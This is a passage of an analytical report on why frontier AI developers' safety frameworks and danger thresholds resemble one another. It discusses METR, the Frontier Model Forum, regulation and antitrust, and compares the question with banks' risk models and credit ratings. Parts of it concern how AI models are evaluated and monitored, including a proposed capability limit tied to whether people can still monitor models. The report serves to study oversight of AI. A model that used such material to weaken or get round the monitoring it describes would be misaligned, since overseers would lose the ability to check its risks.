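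METR, which proposed policies of this kind in 2023, influenced Anthropic from the start. That September, Anthropic credited METR, then called ARC Evals, with inspiring its approach and thanked it for its expertise in testing for autonomous abilities. METR published its primer a week after Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic can't have copied the primer, but it could have learned the same ideas by talking with METR.

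METR had tested for autonomous replication before any company had a framework, so the three developers may have set early thresholds for it because METR, as an adviser, considered it a priority, rather than because a rival did.

METR also offers example drafts to companies that are writing a framework. These drafts could explain why later frameworks have the same parts. They could not explain where companies set their thresholds, because the later companies chose very different ones. Magic used a programming score, xAI limited how often its models answer forbidden questions, and Cohere left out biological weapons.

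### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is much closer to the companies than METR is. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and its members fund it. By June 2025, Amazon and Meta had joined, and all six members had a framework.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes the members' thresholds as "slight variations" on one idea. Each depends on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum calls this an emerging consensus and bases it on discussions with academics, companies and governments.

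Anterola and colleagues examined several dangers and concluded that companies' thresholds differ substantially. For biology, this is compatible with the Forum's summary, because the summary leaves out the details on which the Forum's members disagree. In May 2025, Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Anthropic's required significant help with obtaining, producing or deploying one, for an attacker assumed to have funding and up to a year. The Forum is an industry body with some reason to emphasise consensus, while researchers who want common thresholds have some reason to emphasise fragmentation.

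The Forum probably recorded this consensus more than it created it. OpenAI had a threshold for novices in 2023 and Anthropic had one in 2024, well before the Forum's brief. The brief left the choice of baseline open, and the members have not settled on one since. But members could have discussed thresholds privately at any time after July 2023, and outsiders can't date any such conversations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) followed a month later, and some of its content also seems to come from the members. It lists four features of the dangers a framework should cover: the model adds to existing risk, the harm is severe, the route to it is credible, and the effects could be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI had published five very similar criteria two months earlier. The Forum's list omits only the criterion that tests can measure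 the capability.

Members don't always follow the Forum's consensus either. The same report lists cyberattacks as a danger that companies increasingly agree to include, yet Anthropic removed them from its policy eight months later. The report also gives tens of billions of dollars as an example of catastrophic damage, whereas OpenAI's framework sets its minimum at hundreds of billions.

If the Forum made frameworks alike, its members should resemble one another more than they resemble other companies. METR's twelve companies happen to divide evenly into six members and six non-members. Biological weapons show almost no difference, since all six members cover them and so do five of the others. But five of the six members cover automated AI research, compared with only one non-member, Magic. If the six companies that cover it were scattered at random among the twelve, the chance of finding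 at least five of them in the Forum would be

$$\frac{\binom{6}{5}\binom{6}{1}+\binom{6}{6}\binom{6}{0}}{\binom{12}{6}}=\frac{37}{924}\approx 0.04$$

Either membership or company size could explain this pattern. The members include the companies with the largest research programmes, which have the most reason to worry about automating their own research.

Forum members can disagree about what a shared trial result implies, but when they share a conclusion they are repeating one opinion. The Forum's biology brief offers mainly conclusions. It recommends a threshold, lists abilities to test for, such as helping someone acquire materials or troubleshoot a laboratory protocol, and advises developers to weigh many results together. It cites earlier research but reports no new experiments. It also acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" help, so each company has to judge the hardest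 part for itself. The Forum also describes voluntary channels through which developers disclose risks to one another, which could be used to share evidence.

The brief came out on 12 May 2025, ten days before Anthropic activated its stronger biological protections. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both members, took precautions that summer. Shared guidance on weighing evidence may be one reason all three companies acted without a decisive test result. It is less likely to explain the timing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both warned in February that their models were close to the relevant capability thresholds.

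### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first frameworks that month, although xAI's was a draft. Half of METR's twelve companies therefore published first frameworks within a few weeks of one another, which would look like imitation to anyone who didn't know about the deadline.

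The commitments explain less about what the companies wrote. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, which Anterola and colleagues quote as the central promise, but each company decides what is intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But by METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and only eight for halting development. All twelve describe some form of accountability.

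The companies published on the agreed date, but some left out content they had agreed to include. They would probably have left out less if they had copied one another's first drafts or written from the same template.

### Duties to publish and duties on content

| Rule | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | From August 2025 | Signatories define measurable tiers of risk |
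| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large developers commission independent audits every year from 2028 |

These rules mostly require companies to have a framework and to be open about it, though they do specify some content. The EU Code names four kinds of risk that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. But none of these provisions specifies how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

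OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document alongside their voluntary framework. Comparing each company's two documents shows the effect of the law quite clearly, because the company and the models are the same.

OpenAI's compliance document covers exactly the four risks in the EU Code. These include manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework, and nuclear and radiological weapons, which it had moved to research. The law also lowered the company's threshold for severe harm from thousands of deaths to more than 50.

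OpenAI's biological thresholds did not change, however. The document's second and third tiers for biology match High and Critical almost word for word, including the "novice" and the baseline of 2021. Yet the smallest harm that counts fell from about 2,000 deaths to about 50, a factor of 40. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from its definition of harm, it should have lowered them or explained why the same level suits both definitions. It may have a good explanation for biology, since an attack capable of killing 50 people could often kill many more. This is harder to argue for cyberattacks, because a billion dollars of damage is far more common than hundreds of billions, but OpenAI kept its wording for Critical there too.

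Even the wider coverage is partly in name only. OpenAI's compliance document lists nuclear and radiological weapons, but its tiers mention only biological and chemical ones. OpenAI's approach to manipulation is "exploratory", and the company expects to deal with the danger mostly by monitoring models after release.

Anthropic's compliance document, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI, and loss of control. Two months later, Anthropic removed cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons from its voluntary policy. It may have thought the compliance document now covered them, which would explain the nuclear change more simply than imitation of OpenAI. The law has made Anthropic's and OpenAI's compliance documents more similar in coverage, but the companies can still write different voluntary policies.

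Enforcement gives companies another reason to keep two documents. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so a company that promises more than its rivals takes on more legal risk. OpenAI describes its compliance document as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The risk of fines could lead companies to write similarly modest compliance documents even if none of them read another's.

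The Code's treatment of "similarly safe" models could spread judgements between developers more directly. A developer can do less work on a model if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. OpenAI applies this idea to its reports to European regulators. It reconsiders them every six months and need not update them if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". A developer that compared its model with a rival's would be relying on the rival's judgement. But developers rarely know enough about a rival's closed model to do this, so they will usually compare a new model with an older one of their own. The more likely danger is that a company repeats one of its own mistakes from model to model.

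Audits may become a stronger common influence than any of the written duties. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Few firms can audit a frontier developer, and if the same two or three audit every developer, the industry could adopt their view of what threshold is adequate.

Companies are also helping to shape these laws. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that states should converge on the safeguards in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress could then adopt the result as a national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". Because the state laws built partly on company frameworks, one company's early choice could eventually bind all companies.

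### Proposals for shared limits

OpenAI argued in November 2025 that frontier laboratories should agree on shared safety principles, and compared them to building codes and fire standards. Its proposals became more urgent after the accidents of summer 2026. On 9 September, Lehane promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support", including standards for when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements and incident reporting across countries.

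Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. They now hope to launch the body without that oversight by early 2027, and have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

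On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Amodei, the accord also advocates steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic had committed to these evaluators only 17 days earlier. An agreement can therefore quickly spread one company's practice to others, and a company that adopts such steps under the accord is indirectly following Anthropic as well as keeping an agreement.

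OpenAI's most ambitious proposal is the one it published on 30 November, for agreed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. As a common measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th token in a text of $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

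A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 in 10 would score 10, and one that gave each 1 in 5 would score 5, so lower scores are better. OpenAI thinks the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that OpenAI doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

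Amodei published his principles for legislation the same day. He wants companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would examine the companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the whole industry advances. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei prefers law to self-regulation because a single defecting company could endanger everyone even if the others were careful.

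Amodei and rival OpenAI published plans to pace AI on the same day, which might look like copying or coordination. The rivals had been discussing standards since at least September, and a new Congress was due to take office in January, so they had contacts and a shared reason to publish then. Their plans are also quite different. Amodei's would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's asks laboratories to agree on limits.

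None of these proposals can explain why existing thresholds are alike, because companies wrote the thresholds first. But once a standards body publishes common thresholds, researchers will no longer be able to tell from companies' agreement whether they analysed the risk separately.

### Antitrust

American antitrust law discourages the most open kind of coordination. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that executives have suggested a joint slowdown would need the government's consent, and that Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*,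 September 2026). Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought safety work need not wait for one.

Judges in collusion cases face much the same problem as anyone studying herding. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar conduct alone is not enough to support a claim, because companies may act alike for their own reasons. Plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Among other things, courts consider whether the conduct would have harmed a company if its rivals had not done the same. Anthropic has long argued that pausing alone would harm it, so a joint pause could look suspicious.

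Antitrust law may therefore encourage companies to imitate each other quietly, since a company can match a rival's published threshold without speaking to the rival. It also gives companies a motive to stress that they decided alone, so such statements are weaker evidence of independence now than before the lawsuit. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would at least let companies discuss thresholds more openly.

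### Common thresholds and common mistakes

Common thresholds would make it harder for a company to weaken its standards unnoticed, and OpenAI argues that shared rules would also keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. But shared advice already reduces the number of effectively independent opinions, and a binding standard could reduce it to one, so a mistake in a common threshold could affect every company at once.

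The common minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose would still let any company set a stricter threshold for itself. Much depends on whether companies do so, as an invented example shows. Suppose three developers each have an independent 20% chance of setting a threshold that is too lax, while a standards body, with more experts, has a 10% chance.

| Arrangement | At least one developer is too lax | All three are too lax |
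|---|---|---|
| Each sets its own threshold | 49% | 0.8% |
| All use the common threshold | 10% | 10% |
| Common floor, and each still does its own analysis | 4.9% | 0.08% |

If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a common threshold is much better than separate ones, even though it makes it over ten times as likely that every developer makes the mistake. Separate thresholds look better if the main protection is that somebody notices the danger and warns the others. The floor is best in both cases, because a developer is too lax only if both it and the standards body make the mistake. The 4.9%, for instance, is 10% of 49%.

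That advantage disappears if companies stop analysing the risk and settle at the floor, which returns them to the middle row. Competition pushes them to do this, and OpenAI's own argument for shared rules assumes that extra caution puts a company at a disadvantage. But four of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had biological thresholds in 2025 that went beyond the consensus on non-experts. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026 when no rule required it. A standards body could protect this independence by requiring each company to publish its own analysis, even if the company concludes that the floor is strict enough.

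The table also assumes that the standards body's mistakes are unrelated to the companies' mistakes. A body run by the companies and drawing on their existing frameworks would probably make many of the same mistakes. Stan notes recent criticism of self-regulation from Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive. Government testers or academics with their own data would make the floor a better check, even if they were no more accurate than the companies' experts.

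Even if companies are free to exceed a shared minimum standard, a flaw in the measurement it uses can affect them all. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity. If every company relied on perplexity, they could all fail to notice that such a model was dangerous. A company with a stricter perplexity limit could miss the danger too, unless it also ran its own tests.

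## Evidence from banks' capital models

Large banks estimate how risky their loans are, and those estimates determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks generally find capital expensive, so judging a loan risky burdens a bank much as deciding that a model has crossed a threshold burdens a developer. AI developers make these determinations only about their own models, but several banks often lend to the same company at the same time, so researchers can compare their conclusions about that borrower.

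### How an estimate sets the capital

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors. Under its first accord, a loan to any company in good standing had a risk weight of 100%. Banks needed capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, so a $100 million loan required $8 million of capital. Since Basel II, which the Committee proposed in 2004, banks with approved models can base the weight on their own estimates, mainly of the probability of default (the chance that the borrower fails to repay within a year) and the loss given default (the share of the loan the bank would then lose).

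In simplified form, the capital needed for each dollar lent is

$$K = L\,(p^{*}-p)\,m$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default and $L$ is the loss given default. The term $p^{*}$, calculated from $p$, is the probability of default in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. The multiplier $m$ adjusts for the length of the loan. The formula subtracts $p$ because it covers only unexpected losses, as the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* explains.

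Suppose a bank lends $100 million for two and a half years, expects to lose 45% of it in a default, and puts the probability of default at 1%. In the very bad year that probability rises to about 14%, so

$$K = 0.45 \times (0.140-0.010) \times 1.26 \approx 0.074$$

and the bank needs $7.4 million. If it puts the probability at 0.5% instead, the bad-year figure falls to about 9.8%:

$$K = 0.45 \times (0.098-0.005) \times 1.33 \approx 0.056$$

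Halving its estimate has cut the bank's required capital by a quarter, to $5.6 million, although nothing about the borrower has changed. These results match the risk weights of 92.32% and 69.61% in the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019).

### Several banks, one borrower

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compares risk estimates that supervisors collected from 32 major international banks for a benchmark portfolio of governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each one was. For some outliers, the difference could move a capital ratio of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, though most banks were closer together.

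The banks' estimates were closest for companies and furthest apart for governments. Governments rarely default, and the Committee thought that the resulting lack of data might explain some of the disagreement. If banks imitated each other when they were uncertain, their estimates would be closer where data were scarce, so this pattern suggests that they analysed the risks separately.

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied estimates that the Federal Reserve requested from nine large American banks in May 2011. The sample covered 659 loans, each held by at least two of the banks. When two banks assessed the same loan, their default probabilities differed by 0.17 percentage points or less about half the time. That is nearly half the median probability of 0.36%. More than a tenth of the pairs differed by over one percentage point.

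Firestone and Rezende compared eight banks' estimates with the median bank's. Only three banks differed systematically from the median on default probabilities, but seven did on losses given default. For a loan on which the median bank expected to lose 40.7% in a default, the lowest bank would typically estimate 27.9% and the highest 58.1%. Required capital is proportional to this estimate, so the highest bank would need about twice as much capital as the lowest for identical loans.

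Firestone and Rezende offer several reasons why banks' estimates differed less systematically for defaults than for losses. Banks have more data on defaults, because every loan provides some, while only loans that have defaulted provide data on losses. The rules also define default more clearly than loss, and some banks recover more money from defaulted loans than others. Another possible reason is closer to herding. Banks compare their default estimates with rating agencies' figures, which may have brought those estimates closer together, and until shortly before the study they had few comparable figures for losses.

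The study gives this last explanation little support. Banks should agree most about companies that the agencies rate, but the systematic differences in default estimates appeared only among rated companies. The sample of unrated companies was much smaller, however, so differences there were harder to detect.

### Banks with a reason to report less risk

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) had enough data to study why banks disagreed about default risk. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 shared loans from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's default probability with the median among the banks reporting on the same loan in the same quarter. On average, one bank reported probabilities 25% below the median and another 69% above it.

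Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates of default probability were about 0.07 percentage points lower, roughly a tenth of the sample median of 0.70%. When Plosser and Santos weighted the loans by size, the estimates of banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third.

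Plosser and Santos tested whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic about their borrowers. The pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself at other times, which removes the effect of any lasting optimism. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The interest rates that low-capital banks charged were also less closely related to the probabilities they reported, which suggests that they priced loans using information they had left out of their estimates.

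This study compares banks only with one another, so it can't show that any of them was wrong. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates with what happened afterwards. German banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. So for several years, a company could have a loan from one bank whose estimate determined how much capital it had to hold, and a loan from another whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of defaulting within a year.

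For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when the estimates determined capital than when they did not. At the median estimate, that reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, so they probably knew those loans were no safer. Behn and his co-authors calculate that the capital required for loans under the new system would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if the banks had used actual default rates.

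Banks' risk estimates barely changed when an existing loan moved to the new system, and the largest errors came from loans made after the reform. Two to three years later, models were underestimating defaults on loans from the year after the reform by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than on loans from the year before it. The models became worse at predicting default once their estimates affected how much capital banks had to hold. A developer's tests could become less accurate in the same way once a framework ties costly safeguards to the results, even if nobody deliberately skews them.

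These studies mainly find disagreement and self-serving estimates, not herding. They also show that institutions can make the same error without copying each other. If every bank has the same reason to report a default probability of 0.75% when the true figure is 1%, the average of fifty banks will be no more accurate than the average of five. AI developers also share a reason to judge their models less dangerous than they are.

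The lack of herding among the American banks is less reassuring for AI because the banks reported their estimates confidentially to supervisors and so had few chances to copy one another's figures. AI developers publish their thresholds and announce many of their determinations. The bank studies are good evidence of how institutions judge their own risks in private, but they can't show what the banks would have done if they had seen their rivals' estimates.

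### Forecasts of trading losses

Banks also forecast their possible trading losses. The standard measure, value at risk, is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses the daily forecasts and trading results of six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000.

Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the correlations between pairs of banks' forecasts were as often negative as positive, with no clear pattern. If the banks had been following one another, their forecasts should have risen and fallen together. The correlations were similarly mixed for five-day averages and for August to October 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. The banks' actual trading results moved together more than their forecasts did, with correlations that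 were all positive, though mostly below 0.2.

But a bank's forecast depends on what it owns as well as on how it measures risk. Two banks could use identical models and still produce unrelated forecasts if one was betting on interest rates and the other on currencies. The study is therefore better evidence against herding in trading positions than against herding in methods. Jorion (2005), in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about positions, using quarterly data to show that trading revenues were fairly diversified across American banks.

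The models did share weaknesses. Most of the six banks' forecasts were too cautious in ordinary times, and on average losses exceeded them on fewer than one day in 200. Almost all of these days fell within the same three months of 1998, and some of the losses were far larger than forecast. A simple statistical model, fitted only to each bank's past results, adapted better to the change in volatility. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale a decade later. O'Brien and Szerszen found in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014) that banks' forecasts were highly conservative before the financial crisis, and that losses exceeded them too often, and in clusters, during it.

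The banks' forecasts looked independent on most days but failed together when markets changed. A shared practical difficulty is a likelier cause than herding. A large trading portfolio can depend on several thousand prices and rates, so all the banks had to simplify. Developers' capability tests may have a similar weakness. Even if companies' scores differ on ordinary tests, they could all have missed the same new kind of attack.

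### Following peers in liquidity

The best evidence that banks follow each other concerns liquidity, a bank's ability to pay what it owes without selling assets at a loss. *Liquidity Risk and Collective Moral Hazard* (Bonfim and Kim, 2019) reports "strong and robust evidence of peer effects" in how banks managed liquidity risk before the global financial crisis, and suggests that collective moral hazard played a part.

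Because of the reflection problem, a bank's resemblance to its peers is not enough to show that it follows them. In *Liquidity risk in banking* (2012), an earlier version of the study, Bonfim and Kim predicted each peer's liquidity from the peer's own characteristics, such as its size and profitability, and tested whether other banks' choices followed these predictions. A bank presumably did not cause its peers' size or profitability, so if its liquidity moves with their predicted liquidity, the influence probably runs from the peers to the bank. The method is less convincing if those characteristics reflect conditions that all the banks shared, such as a boom in their home market.

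With this correction, Bonfim and Kim found significant herding only among the largest banks. This result fits collective moral hazard, since those banks had the most reason to expect a rescue. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the largest banks watch one another because they compete for the same investors. In either case, the banks were copying how much risk others took rather than others' estimates of how large the risk was. The closest equivalent for AI developers would be matching a rival's safeguards while privately disagreeing about the danger.

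Silva, in *Strategic complementarity in banks' funding liquidity choices and financial stability*, calls the empirical work on banks' strategic liquidity choices "surprisingly scarce". End and Tabbae (2012) found that banks' changes to their balance sheets became more dependent on one another during the crisis, but a crisis gives every bank a reason to make the same changes at the same time, even if none is copying another.

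### When institutions share a model

Institutions can make the same mistakes without watching each other if they all buy their risk models from the same suppliers. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer studied this in *A simulation of the insurance industry* (2022). They were concerned that European rules require insurers to use certified risk models and that only a few firms provide them. In their simulation, insurers collect premiums, pay for rare catastrophes and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. When the industry used too few models, more insurers failed, more claims went unpaid and the industry's total profits were lower. Reinsurance reduced these effects but did not eliminate them.

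For example, suppose there are twelve insurers and four kinds of catastrophe, and every available model underestimates exactly one kind. If all twelve insurers use the same model, all of them will be short of money when the kind it underestimates happens. If three insurers use each of four models, and each model underestimates a different kind, any one catastrophe will leave only three insurers short, even though the average quality of the models is the same.

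The simulation shows how shared models could damage an industry, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The benefit of using several models depends on their having different blind spots, so four models built from the same flawed data would help much less. For AI, the equivalent of a risk model might be a public benchmark or a contractor that runs biological tests for several developers. A second contractor would add little protection if it asked the same questions.

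### Benchmarks that show banks where they stand

After the 2013 exercise, the Basel Committee said that supervisors and banks were using information on banks' relative positions to improve consistency. Supervisors can use these comparisons to find a bank that is underestimating its risk. But a bank that learns how it compares with its rivals can also move its estimates towards theirs without learning anything new about its borrowers.

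Plosser and Santos warn that a bank facing formal comparisons might report what it thinks other lenders believe about a loan, instead of what it believes itself. They compare this to the newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will find prettiest. Such reporting would be the reputational herding that Scharfstein and Stein describe, with a supervisor as the audience.

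Suppose five banks estimate a borrower's probability of default at 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 1.5%, and the true figure is 1.2%. Each bank then sees the median, 0.6%, and moves its estimate halfway towards it.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the comparison | 0.40% | 0.60% | 1.50% | 0.78% |
| After the comparison | 0.50% | 0.60% | 1.05% | 0.69% |

The gap between the lowest and highest estimates has halved, which a supervisor who wanted consistency would see as an improvement. But the average has moved further from the truth, because the bank with the highest estimate lowered it the most. The same adjustment would help in other cases, such as when the highest estimate is a mistake. The supervisor can't tell from the spread alone whether the adjustment has made the average more or less accurate.

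Comparing estimates with outcomes avoids this problem. The European Banking Authority appears to do some of this in its benchmarking of banks in the European Union. Its report on the 2025 exercise, EBA (2026), includes actual default and loss rates over the last year and the last five years. A bank whose estimates are above the median can then defend them by showing that its borrowers do default more often. These comparisons are least useful for borrowers that hardly ever default, and those are the borrowers banks disagreed about most in 2013.

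Banks can also see their peers' views through commercial services. In *Response to BCBS Consultative Document*, its 2016 submission to a Basel consultation, the data company Credit Benchmark said it collects default and loss estimates from leading banks every month, combines and anonymises them, and sends the results back to the contributors. The company, which has a commercial interest in the service, says it helps banks and regulators monitor risk assessments. Pooling gives a small bank evidence it could not gather alone, but it also creates a consensus figure that a nervous risk manager can cite.

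Researchers have not established whether such comparisons have made banks herd. Banks can disagree about a loan they share. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used default probabilities that American banks reported to the Federal Reserve for the same borrower and loan, and found more disagreement on larger loans and in larger lending groups. To detect herding, researchers would need each bank's estimate from before and after it saw the benchmark, and would have to check whether the change made the estimate more accurate.

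### Limits on what a model can save

Regulators have also limited how far a low risk estimate can reduce the capital a bank must hold. The Basel Committee does not let banks use a default probability below 0.05% for most borrowers. It also bars banks from using their own estimates of loss given default for some kinds of borrower.

The broadest limit is the output floor, which the Committee added in December 2017. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights, which don't depend on its own models. If a bank's only assets are $100 billion of corporate loans like the one in the earlier example, all with a standard weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets can't be lower than $72.5 billion.

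| Bank's estimate of default probability | Risk-weighted assets from its model | Risk-weighted assets with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $92.3 billion | $92.3 billion |
| 0.5% | $69.6 billion | $72.5 billion |
| 0.25% | $49.5 billion | $72.5 billion |

Once the bank's estimate is low enough to reach the floor, lowering the estimate further saves no capital. The floor therefore limits the reward for self-serving estimates without requiring a supervisor to prove that any particular estimate is wrong. However, a bank whose borrowers really are very safe gets no credit for it either, and may decide to lend to riskier ones. The same standard weights also determine required capital at every bank that reaches the floor, so an error in those weights would affect all of them.

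Nobody can yet observe the floor's full effect. The European Union began phasing it in at 50% in 2025, and its law provides for the full 72.5% in 2030. So far the benefit has mostly been calculated rather than observed, and the studies of biased estimates cover the years before the floor existed.

AI developers could do something similar by promising a minimum level of protection that doesn't depend on their own test results. Anthropic comes close with its rule of applying its stronger biological protections to every model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

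### What carries over to AI developers

| | Banks | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the judgement | Supervisors approve the models and see the estimates | Mostly the company, with some outside evaluators |
| What they judge | The same quantity, often for the same borrower | Different thresholds, applied to their own models |
| Can rivals see the judgement? | Mostly not, except through benchmarks | Often, because companies publish it |
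| Record of outcomes | Many loans, with some defaults every year | Some incidents, but no catastrophe of the kind the thresholds describe |

The comparison between banks and AI developers holds best for incentives. In both industries, the institution that makes the judgement bears the consequences of an unfavourable result and has considerable discretion in reaching it. Behn et al. found that banks underestimated risk even though supervisors had approved their models, and did so more where the rules gave them more discretion. Developers have even more discretion because they write their own thresholds as well as apply them, as though a bank could also choose the formula that converts its estimates into capital requirements. This evidence suggests that a shared incentive to underestimate risk deserves at least as much attention as herding.

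Some developers resisted that temptation. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without a decisive test result. Reputation may explain some of the difference from banks, because customers, staff and reporters notice when a developer calls its model safe, while hardly anyone outside a bank sees its estimate for a single loan.

The record of outcomes carries over least well to frontier AI. If a bank has 10,000 similar loans and claims a default probability of 0.75%, it should expect about 75 defaults a year. If the true probability is 1%, it will see about 100, which is more than chance would usually produce if defaults were independent. Defaults are not independent in a recession, but after several years a supervisor would still have a fair idea that the bank's estimate was too low.

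For catastrophes, a few quiet years say very little. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same each year and the years are independent, the chance of three years without one is $(1-q)^3$, where $q$ is the annual risk. That chance is still 5% when

$$q = 1-0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

so three years without a catastrophe can't, by themselves, rule out even a very high annual risk at the usual standard of evidence. Other evidence makes a risk that high implausible, but it comes from tests and expert judgement, which are the things developers might be getting wrong together.

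Bonfim and Kim's method can't be used for AI developers either. They needed data on many banks over several years to predict what a peer would do from its characteristics. There are a dozen developers, and most have rarely revised their frameworks, so there is far too little data.

The same-borrower comparison, by contrast, would work with a small number of developers. An evaluator such as the UK AI Security Institute could give several companies identical test results for one unnamed model and ask each, privately, whether the model crosses the company's threshold and how likely it is to enable serious harm. The first answers would show how much the companies disagree when the evidence is the same. The evaluator could then reveal everyone's answers and ask again. A company that changed its mind after seeing only its rivals' conclusions, without their reasons, would be herding. But the companies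 would know they were in a study, and might answer more independently than they would when a launch depends on the answer.

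## Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D for default, and researchers usually count about twenty steps, called notches. Three agencies issue most ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) each had roughly 40% of the market around 2010, and Fitch had about 15%. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating, so an agency that is stricter than its rivals may lose customers.

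Ratings are much better suited to tests of copying than banks' confidential estimates. Several agencies rate the same bond and publish every change with a date, so rivals can see it and react, and the bond later either pays or defaults. The grades also have numerical meanings, which differ slightly because Moody's grades by expected loss and S&P and Fitch grade by the probability of default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* includes a table of the loss rates for Moody's grades. Outsiders can therefore check whether AAA bonds perform as their grade implies, but they can't check an AI developer's threshold of "meaningful" help to a novice in the same way.

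### Who changes a rating first

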